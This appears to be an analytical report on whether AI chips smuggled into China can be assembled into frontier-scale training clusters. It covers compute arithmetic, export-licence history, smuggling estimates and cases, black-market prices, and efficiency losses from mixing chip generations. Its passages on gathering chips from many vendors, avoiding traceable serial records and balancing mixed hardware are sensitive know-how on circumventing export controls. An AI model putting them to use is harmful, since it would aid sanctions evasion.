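# Whether smuggled AI chips can be assembled into frontier-scale training clusters

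## What a frontier-scale training cluster requires

Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those at issue here are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China, but many have reached China without one through buyers and intermediaries in other countries. Their importance for advanced AI depends both on how many there are and on whether the people who obtain them can make them work as one machine. Two hundred servers spread across ten buildings can run AI models that answer questions from the public, but they cannot train a model as large as those of the leading American laboratories, which takes a cluster of about a hundred thousand chips or more working on one calculation for months.

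### From the chip to the cluster

The usual yardstick is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The Nvidia datasheet that Cisco hosts gives it 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a maximum draw of 700 watts. The same sheet lists 900 GB per second for NVLink, Nvidia's very fast connection between accelerators, and 128 GB per second for PCIe, the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer. NVIDIA (2023) offers H100s on ready-made boards of four or eight, under the name HGX, and server makers build a machine around the board with conventional processors, storage and network cards. The eight-GPU server that results is self-contained: with power and cooling it does useful work alone. (The newer Blackwell generation also comes in racks where 72 chips share one NVLink network.)

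A second, slower network, called the scale-out network, connects these servers using either InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA pairs the H100 with InfiniBand, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does the same with its H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's servers as using NVLink internally and InfiniBand between them at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second in each direction. An H100's NVLink carries 450 GB per second each way, so data moves about nine times faster within a server than between servers.

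Whether this drop in speed matters depends on the job. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is easy to split up. For the first stage, in which the model reads the user's text, DeepSeek groups four servers, or 32 H800s, into one unit. A second unit can serve other users without communicating with the first. An operator can therefore add capacity a few servers at a time and spread it across different cities, and a breakdown in one unit stops only that unit's output.

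Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) over a very large body of text. In a coherent training run, all the chips adjust the same set of parameters. Each group of chips processes a different share of the text and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups get different results because their text differs, so the cluster averages the results and applies the same change everywhere before the next step can begin. A long run repeats this many thousands of times. Without this averaging, the groups would produce separate models, each with a fraction of the training.

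Chips also exchange data because large models do not fit on one chip, or even in one server. DeepSeek-V3, released by DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, while a server with eight 80 GB chips holds 640 GB. Training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Engineers split the model across chips, which must pass half-finished results to each other within every step, before any averaging starts. DeepSeek-V3 creates further traffic because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each word fragment (token) goes to a few specialised sub-networks that may sit on other servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) devotes separate sections to communication between servers and to ways of overlapping that communication with computation.

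A training cluster runs only as fast as its slowest part. If one server in a thousand lags, or one cable drops data, the other 999 servers have to wait. The same fault in a cluster used for inference would reduce its capacity by only a thousandth.

### The sizing formula

A simple product gives the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up the work:

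**total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could compute without interruption. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. Delays in fetching data, communication between chips and stops after failures account for the lost speed.

Manufacturers' advertised peak speeds overstate what chips can do in ordinary training. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but an asterisk marks this as the speed of a mode that skips half the numbers in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not use that mode, so the relevant figure is the "dense" speed, which is half as high, about 989 TFLOP/s. US export ratings can be used to check this, because they multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys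 a New Toaster* (2026) lists ratings of 15,832 for the H100 and 36,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Dividing by 16 gives 989.5 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 2,250 for the B200.

In a 100-day training run at 40% utilisation, one H100 contributes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and one B200 about 7.8 × 10²¹. The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching that in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s or 64,000 B200s.

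DeepSeek-V3 is at the other end of the range. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that it uses 37 billion active parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to running about 960 H100s for 100 days. DeepSeek actually used 2,048 H800s for 56 days, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

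That run also provides a check on the 40% assumption. Its 2.788 million chip-hours imply that each H800 averaged about 330 TFLOP/s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so utilisation was about a third of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, and utilisation measured against that peak was lower still. By this example, 40% is a little high, and it assumes a competent team on well-matched hardware. At 20% utilisation, the Grok 4 figure doubles to about 293,000 H100s.

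Extending a training run to 200 days reduces the number of H100s needed to 73,000, but the frontier advances during the extra time. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, it would grow by more than 50% during an extra 100 days of training.

### A thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand

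Three cluster sizes are enough to organise most of the evidence on smuggled chips. The table uses the same assumptions for each, including that every chip is an H100.

| Chips | Eight-GPU servers | FLOP in 100 days | Published run of similar size | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 years |
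| 100,000 | 12,500 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | between Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 | about 5 months |

The figures for the two Claude models, from the American company Anthropic, are rough. Epoch AI derives 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from remarks about its cost, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a firmer example for the middle row. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for its training. It used about eight times as many chips as DeepSeek, or roughly 16,000, so the run would have taken about eleven weeks. Doubao-pro, from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, also belongs in this row. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to about 7,300 H100s running for 100 days.

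Only the last row is frontier scale. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis opened with about 100,000 H100s. xAI used it to train Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. That could power about 675,000 H100s, even allowing twice the chip's own 700 watts for each to cover the servers, network and cooling.

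It is hard to know how far the frontier has moved since Grok 4. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and that estimate relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Another year of fivefold growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require about 730,000 H100s or 320,000 B200s for 100 days. This is an extrapolation, and growth is not smooth. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A hundred thousand H100s is best treated as the lower end of frontier scale in 2026.

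These estimates count only the final training run. Laboratories spend much more on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run shrank. A developer with scattered chips would therefore need more computing power in total than these estimates indicate, but could run many of the experiments on separate clusters because they are small.

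DeepSeek-V3 performed as well as or better than Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats this as proof that export controls cannot fully keep China from near-frontier models. A sceptic could also use it to argue that frontier scale is the wrong thing to measure. The result is a good argument against assuming that a thousand chips are harmless, but it is weaker evidence that scale has stopped mattering, because a developer with a hundred times the hardware can adopt the same efficiencies. The paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

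### Which chips needed a licence, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets the rules and has changed them often enough that the same chip model can be contraband in one year and a legal import in another.

| Chip | Licence required for China | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | From October 2022 | Licence still required |
| H800 | From October 2023 | Licence still required |
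| H20 | From April 2025 | Cleared again in mid-2025; Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation in November 2026 |
| H200 | Since its launch | Case-by-case review since January 2026; same halt |
| Blackwell (B200, B300, NVL72 racks) | Since its launch | Washington has never allowed sales |

The 2022 rule tested a chip's connection speed as well as its arithmetic performance, so Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence by slowing its NVLink and leaving its arithmetic unchanged. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, and the H800 then needed a licence. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was much weaker in arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) rates the H200 at roughly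 six times the H20's performance. By that ratio, a Grok 4-sized run would take nearly 900,000 H20s. The H20 came under a licence requirement in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

The most important case now is the H200, which has 141 GB of memory but the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100 in the formula. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half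 the quantity shipped to American customers.

The United States approved chip sales to China much faster than the chips arrived. The administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that in May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors. The first deliveries came in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) noted that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet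 companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips (the family of the H100, H200 and H20) to China, and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* described this as a notable shift for a company that had fought for years for such sales. The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, whom Kress had replaced, was back as chief executive by early December and argued before Congress that Nvidia should be able to sell to China, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported.

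Some Chinese companies have reached the ten-thousand-chip scale through licensed trade alone. The stock of chips in Hong Kong is about four times what a Grok 4-sized run requires. If Beijing let those chips in and one company could use a quarter of them, the question of whether smuggled chips can make a frontier-scale cluster would be much less urgent.

### Smuggling, diversion and rental

A chip is diverted if someone sends it away from its declared buyer or destination, whether or not it reaches China. It is smuggled if someone physically moves it into China without the required US licence. A server that goes from its declared owner in Malaysia to an undeclared one nearby is diverted but not smuggled. An H800 that a Chinese company bought in the summer of 2023 is neither, and remains legal stock despite later rule changes.

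Unlike smuggling, offshore rental lets a Chinese company use chips that stay in a data centre outside China. The customer can get a modern cluster with the manufacturer's support. By January 2025 this was a large business. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud services. He also pointed to about three gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in Malaysia, much of which he thought was for Chinese companies.

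The legal status of these rentals is disputed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies on such chips was a red flag for military use. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain one. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

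The new threshold is low, at 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, by National Law Review's calculation. Facilities that operate as a linked whole count together. BIS has therefore set the threshold just under the smallest of the three scales, at about the computing power that DeepSeek-V3 needed. If the rule stands, companies that used to rent computing power abroad will have more reason to look for smuggled hardware, though the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States.

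The categories can overlap within one firm. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026 and rent them out. For more than two years, the authorities have been investigating whether it also diverted some to China. A chip's model can help show whether it was smuggled. A Blackwell chip in mainland China almost certainly arrived without a licence, since Washington has never permitted its sale there. An H200 was nearly as strong evidence of smuggling until August 2026, when the first licensed deliveries arrived. Telling a smuggled H200 from a legal one now requires paperwork.

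## How many smuggled chips one buyer can gather

Smugglers have probably moved enough Nvidia hardware into China to fill several frontier-scale clusters, but no single company there necessarily has enough to fill one. The national total combines purchases by many buyers, while a single training run can use only the chips that one developer controls and can link together. Researchers have estimated the total with some care, but the evidence for the largest single holding comes from indictments, press reports and corporate filings, and the chips can usually be traced only as far as a broker.

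### The total that reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and close to what xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes offshore rental.

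Epoch AI estimated the figure twice, once by counting smuggled chips as they leave the legitimate supply chain and once by counting them as they reach users. Every smuggled chip must do both, so the two counts should be roughly equal.

Epoch AI starts its diversion count with a list of alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that left their declared buyer but never reached China, then scales the result up for undiscovered cases. The median estimate is 530,000.

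The resale count multiplies the number of vendors on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through a vendor. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The weakest input is the share of diversion that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The final interval is wide largely because of this guess, and it may still be too narrow. The lower ends of the two counts are 180,000 and 230,000, but the combined estimate starts at 290,000. That increase reflects no extra evidence and comes from averaging the two sets of simulations,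 which trims the extremes.

Other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025 to get 452,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the gap between his estimate and Epoch AI's comes from the mix of chips, since Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

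If one buyer owned every smuggled chip, the median estimate would be enough for four and a half clusters of 146,000 H100s, the number needed to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The low estimate would be enough for two clusters and the high estimate for eleven. The median would fall short of the 730,000 H100s needed if the largest run has grown fivefold since Grok 4. At the median estimate, a buyer who wanted one Grok 4-sized cluster would have had to obtain 22% of all the chips smuggled over the whole period.

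### The size of a consignment

In 2023 reporters found sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s. By 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist, brokers were selling hundreds or thousands. The table compares the main reported cases with the 146,000-H100 cluster. The first five rows count each chip as one H100, and the last two use Epoch AI's conversions. The row for Gate of the Era, a Chinese reseller, applies Epoch AI's conversion for the wider market to that company's sales.

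| Case | Size | Share of a 146,000-H100 cluster | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's usual orders, 2024 | 200 to 300 chips | 0.2% | Vendor's account to a newspaper |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | 1.2% | Plea deal |
| Broker's deal for $103 million | about 2,000 chips | 1.4% | Press report |
| Broker's deal for $120 million | 2,400 chips | 1.6% | Press report |
| Broker's deal for $230 million | 4,800 chips | 3.3% | Press report |
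| Gate of the Era, 2025 | nearly $400 million, or about 18,000 H100-equivalents | 12% | Press report |
| Megaspeed's unaccounted chips | about 111,000 H100-equivalents | 76% | Under investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
| Supermicro case | about 141,000 H100-equivalents | 97% | Criminal charges, not yet proven |

The case with the strongest evidence is one of the smallest. On 8 December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, its action against a US-based operation centred on the company Hao Global. According to The Wire China, the operation smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hao Global's H100s as having reached China.

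The figures in the middle of the table come from news reports. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online, many of them with dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops, and one vendor told the paper about orders of 200 to 300 chips. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion of AI chips had entered China illegally since April, while the H20 required an export licence. Gate of the Era, a reseller, accounted for nearly $400 million of that, probably through sales to several customers.

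Two more of Epoch AI's entries, for about 5,600 and 10,000 H100s, total $390 million. That matches the amount in a Singapore case in which, according to Grunewald and Fist, authorities arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers.

Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, so the total depends heavily on how strong the evidence for them is.

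DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and that the company is cooperating with investigators. The prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary, called Company-1 in the indictment, and that most of the servers went on to China. The only quantity they explicitly place in China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the whole case, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. This is the best evidence that the channel could move many chips quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of who ended up with them. The prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and passed them to a network of brokers. Epoch AI's account does not trace the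 servers beyond those brokers.

The Megaspeed allegation is weaker because it begins with a gap in an inventory. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, the Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in Malaysian warehouses or somewhere else. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place, and a month later that it had inspected more warehouses, without saying how many chips were there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays two later Bloomberg findings that make Nvidia's assurances harder to rely on. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Malaysian trade records also show Megaspeed importing 17,544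 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it cut the company off.

Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%* notes that the administration cited a risk of diversion but has presented no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Epoch AI's simulations allow for this possibility, since the amount Megaspeed diverted can be as low as zero.

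### From a consignment to a single owner

One company, Megaspeed, collected more than a hundred thousand advanced GPUs, but it bought them openly, as a recognised Nvidia partner, for data centres outside China. Nobody has documented a smuggled holding of that size inside China.

The recipients whom reporters have been able to identify are far smaller. The 2,400-chip order went to a maker of electrical appliances, and it was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), carrying a New York Times investigation, traced nearly 400 servers to three companies connected with a former Megaspeed executive. At eight chips each that would be about 3,200 chips, divided among Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. (A later section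 takes up the Shanghai site.)

A buyer could gather more chips by buying from many vendors. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so once they arrive, a company can buy them much like any other product. But each vendor has few to sell. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range for a vendor's annual sales, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1,600 chips. Six or seven vendors of that size could supply 10,000 chips in a year. Gathering 146,000 H100s in a year would take everything that about 90 such vendors sell, and reporters found roughly that many vendors in 2024. A dozen vendors at the top of the range could also supply 146,000, if there are a dozen that large and they sell to no one else.

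This reasoning could miss a large technology company that arranges its own imports through a shell company. Journalists find vendors because vendors have to advertise, but such a company would leave much less evidence. It is also the kind of buyer most likely to want a frontier-scale cluster. Epoch AI assumes that 18% of smuggled chips bypass the vendors. At the median total, that is about 119,000 H100-equivalents. If a single company had arranged all of those imports, it would have most of the chips needed for a Grok 4-sized cluster.

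There are two reasons to doubt that a single buyer has gathered a very large number of smuggled chips. All the known diversion cases ran through middlemen. The largest Chinese companies could also rent clusters abroad at much less legal risk, so the buyers best able to afford a huge smuggled cluster had the least need for one. The new licence rule for offshore data centres weakens the second reason. On the present evidence, it is easy to believe that one buyer has 10,000 smuggled chips, but a buyer with 100,000 would have to be a company that investigators have missed altogether.

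### Whole servers instead of loose cards

The goods have changed along with the quantities, from loose cards to eight-GPU servers. A loose card is one accelerator on its own circuit board, which plugs into an ordinary computer. A buyer with 400 cards still has to find suitable machines to put them in, and the cards then communicate over PCIe instead of an NVLink board. An eight-GPU server arrives assembled, with its chips already joined by NVLink, and the buyer then has to connect the servers to each other.

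Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for cards offered about 400 GPUs on average, and those for servers offered about 1,200 GPUs, or 150 servers. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Still, a buyer could in principle get 150 matching servers from one listing, which would be slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training run required under the 100-day assumptions.

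Some hardware still enters China in pieces. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips dismantled overseas and brought into China, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

Whole servers are also easier to trace. The manufacturer records each server's serial number, and the New York Times identified the machines at the three Chinese companies by matching those records with serial numbers in regulatory filings. A buyer who pledges servers as security for a loan, as several of these companies did, may put their serial numbers on file.

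### What the black market adds to the price

Epoch AI gives both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two of the brokers' deals. In the smaller deal, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In the larger, $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. The smaller deal's markup per chip would add about $265 million to the price of a 10,000-chip cluster, and the larger deal's would add about $104 million.

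The buyers in both deals paid about $50,000 per chip, as did the buyer of the 2,400 chips. But the original price was $25,000 per chip in one deal and $37,500 in the other. Perhaps the first figure covers only the chip and the second includes part of the price of the server. That would help explain why Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, with delivery in weeks, while Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

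A smuggled 10,000-H100 cluster would cost roughly $500 million before networking, buildings and power. Blackwell chips may be better value. DNA India reported that one Chinese company paid nearly $15 million for 28 Blackwell servers, or about $535,000 each. If each server contained eight B200s, that works out to about $67,000 per chip, but only about $30,000 for the computing power of one H100.

None of this would stop a large company, since even the higher premium on 10,000 chips is about 3% of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2025. The premium would be harder for a start-up or a university to afford, which may be one reason so many orders are for a few hundred chips.

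### Why slow accumulation loses ground

A company that bought smuggled chips one deal at a time would fall further behind the frontier if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year. Suppose it began in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and closed a 4,800-chip deal every month, each as large as the biggest single deal in the press reports. After a year it would have 57,600 H100s, or 8% of the 730,000 needed to match the largest run by then. After two years it would have 115,200, or 3% of the requirement at that point. It would not have enough chips to repeat Grok 4's run until early 2028, about two and a half years after xAI had finished it.

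Newer chips help, but even if every deal consisted of B200s, the buyer's holding after one year would be equivalent to about 131,000 H100s, or 18% of the requirement. The buyer would also probably have bought whatever was on sale each month and so own several chip models, which creates other difficulties.

To keep pace, a buyer would have to increase its purchases fivefold every year. The trade as a whole has grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI's median estimates rose threefold, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and it attributes part of the rise to the H20 restrictions. Growth in 2026 may have been slower still, because American authorities had by then disrupted several of the largest known operations. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that since 19 November, shipments of high-end accelerators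 to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have also needed licences, with exemptions for American companies.

Gathering enough chips is much easier for a buyer with a fixed target. At one 4,800-chip deal a month, a buyer can collect a 10,000-chip cluster in a little over two months, and the cluster can do the same amount of work however far the frontier advances.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia long played down the smuggling trade. In October 2026, a spokesperson said that governments and the press had identified only "insignificant diversion" of its products (Mint, citing Bloomberg). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's.

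On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

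## Mixed chip models in one training job

A buyer who takes whatever the brokers have each month will soon own several chip models. Mixing them hardly matters for inference, but it can waste more than half of the computing power in a single training run.

### The slowest chip sets the pace

Ordinary training software gives every chip the same amount of work. Strati, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sailor*, point out that two widely used packages, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, assume identical GPUs. If the GPUs differ, the fast ones finish early and sit idle, so every chip in effect runs at the speed of the slowest. The usable share of the cluster's combined speed is:

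**efficiency = number of chips × slowest speed ÷ sum of all speeds**

A cluster might be half H100s, at 989 TFLOP/s, and half A100s, the previous generation, at 312 TFLOP/s. Each pair has a combined speed of 1,301 TFLOP/s but delivers only twice the slower chip's speed, which is 624 TFLOP/s, or 48% of the total. This loss is in addition to the ordinary ones, so a team that would reach 40% utilisation on matched chips would reach about 19% on this cluster.

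This cluster would run faster with the A100s switched off, because the H100s alone deliver 989 TFLOP/s for every 624 that the mixture delivers. When every chip gets an equal share of the work, including the A100s raises total throughput only if they make up more than about 68% of the chips.

The table applies the formula to four half-and-half mixtures, using 16-bit speeds. The A100 and H20 figures come from *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026).

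| Mixture | Speeds (TFLOP/s) | Efficiency with equal shares | Output relative to the faster half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 989 and 989 | 100% | 200% |
| H100 and B200 | 989 and 2,250 | 61% | 88% |
| A100 and H100 | 312 and 989 | 48% | 63% |
| H20 and H100 | 148 and 989 | 26% | 30% |

A buyer of smuggled chips can combine the H100, H200 and H800 (first row) in one run with little loss, because all three do arithmetic at the same speed, although the H800's slower NVLink causes some delay. Mixtures that cross generations or include the H20 lose more performance.

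### Unequal shares of work

Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving faster chips more work, such as a larger share of the data. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of A100s and H100s, each group holds a full copy of the model, and each step processes 1,024 passages of text. If the A100s take 246 passages and the H100s take 778, both groups finish at almost the same moment. The cluster then weights its average by the number of passages each group processed, so the result is the same as with an even split, apart from rounding.

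The other way is to give faster chips more of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, and a cluster can divide them so that each group of chips holds a consecutive set and passes its results to the next group. With a 32-layer model, putting 8 layers on the A100s and 24 on the H100s brings the two groups' processing times within about 5% of each other.

Layers are a coarse unit for dividing work, though. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, give the example of a 40-layer model split into eight stages of five layers, where moving one layer changes a stage's workload by 20%. Data can be divided much more finely, since by their count the batch that DeepSeek-V3 processed in each step was at least 251 times as large as its number of layers.

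Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Guo (2025), in *Zorse*, argues for combining the two methods and for allowing different GPUs within one data-sharing group. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, divide only the layers between vendors, because neighbouring stages need only simple transfers, whereas averaging across unlike chips can cause unpredictable delays. This objection is weaker for a buyer with only Nvidia chips, because Nvidia's communication library already works across its chip generations (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *HetCCL*).

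### What unequal shares leave unsolved

Memory is the largest remaining problem. A chip that takes more layers must also store more parameters and intermediate results, but an H100 with 80 GB has the same memory as the larger version of the A100, despite being three times as fast. In the 32-layer example, the H100s would hold three-quarters of the model with half of the total memory.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Both had 64 GB of memory, but one was about 1.2 times as fast as the other. They tested two earlier systems that balance work by moving layers. On a model with 350 million parameters, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest. On a 175-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 1.9, and up to 32% of the computing power sat idle. With the memory limit removed, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 at every model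 size. Their own system, which moves data instead, trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the earlier ones on mixtures of Ascend chips, the largest with 1,024 chips.

Meng and colleagues divided a 32-layer model between chips from two unnamed vendors, one with 32 GB of memory and the other with 64 GB. When they split the layers by measured speed, the smaller chips ran out of memory and the job crashed. When they split them by memory, the job ran at 55 TFLOP/s. The two kinds of chip had reached 70 and 86 TFLOP/s when each ran its own part of the model alone, so the combination delivered 35% of their summed speed. A partial remedy is to have the chips with less memory discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, while the others keep theirs. This requires extra arithmetic, and the planning software must choose settings for each kind of chip separately.

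Mixing chips also causes losses when they support different number formats. The H100 can calculate in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles its peak speed, but the A100 cannot. A developer who combines them can run everything in 16 bits, which gives up the H100s' faster mode, or use FP8 on the H100s and 16 bits on the A100s. The second option widens the speed gap between the chips from about threefold to about sixfold and makes parts of the model round their numbers differently. H100s and B200s both support FP8, so combining them gives up only FP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips such as the B200 add.

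NVLink speed also differs between generations. Wang and colleagues list 4.8 terabytes per second for an eight-A100 server, or 600 GB per second per chip, against 900 GB per second for the H100. The two generations do not have to share these links, because vendors sell accelerators as complete servers and different chip models exchange data only over the scale-out network. But the best way to divide a layer among the eight chips in a server depends on how fast they can exchange data, so an older server may need different settings from a newer one.

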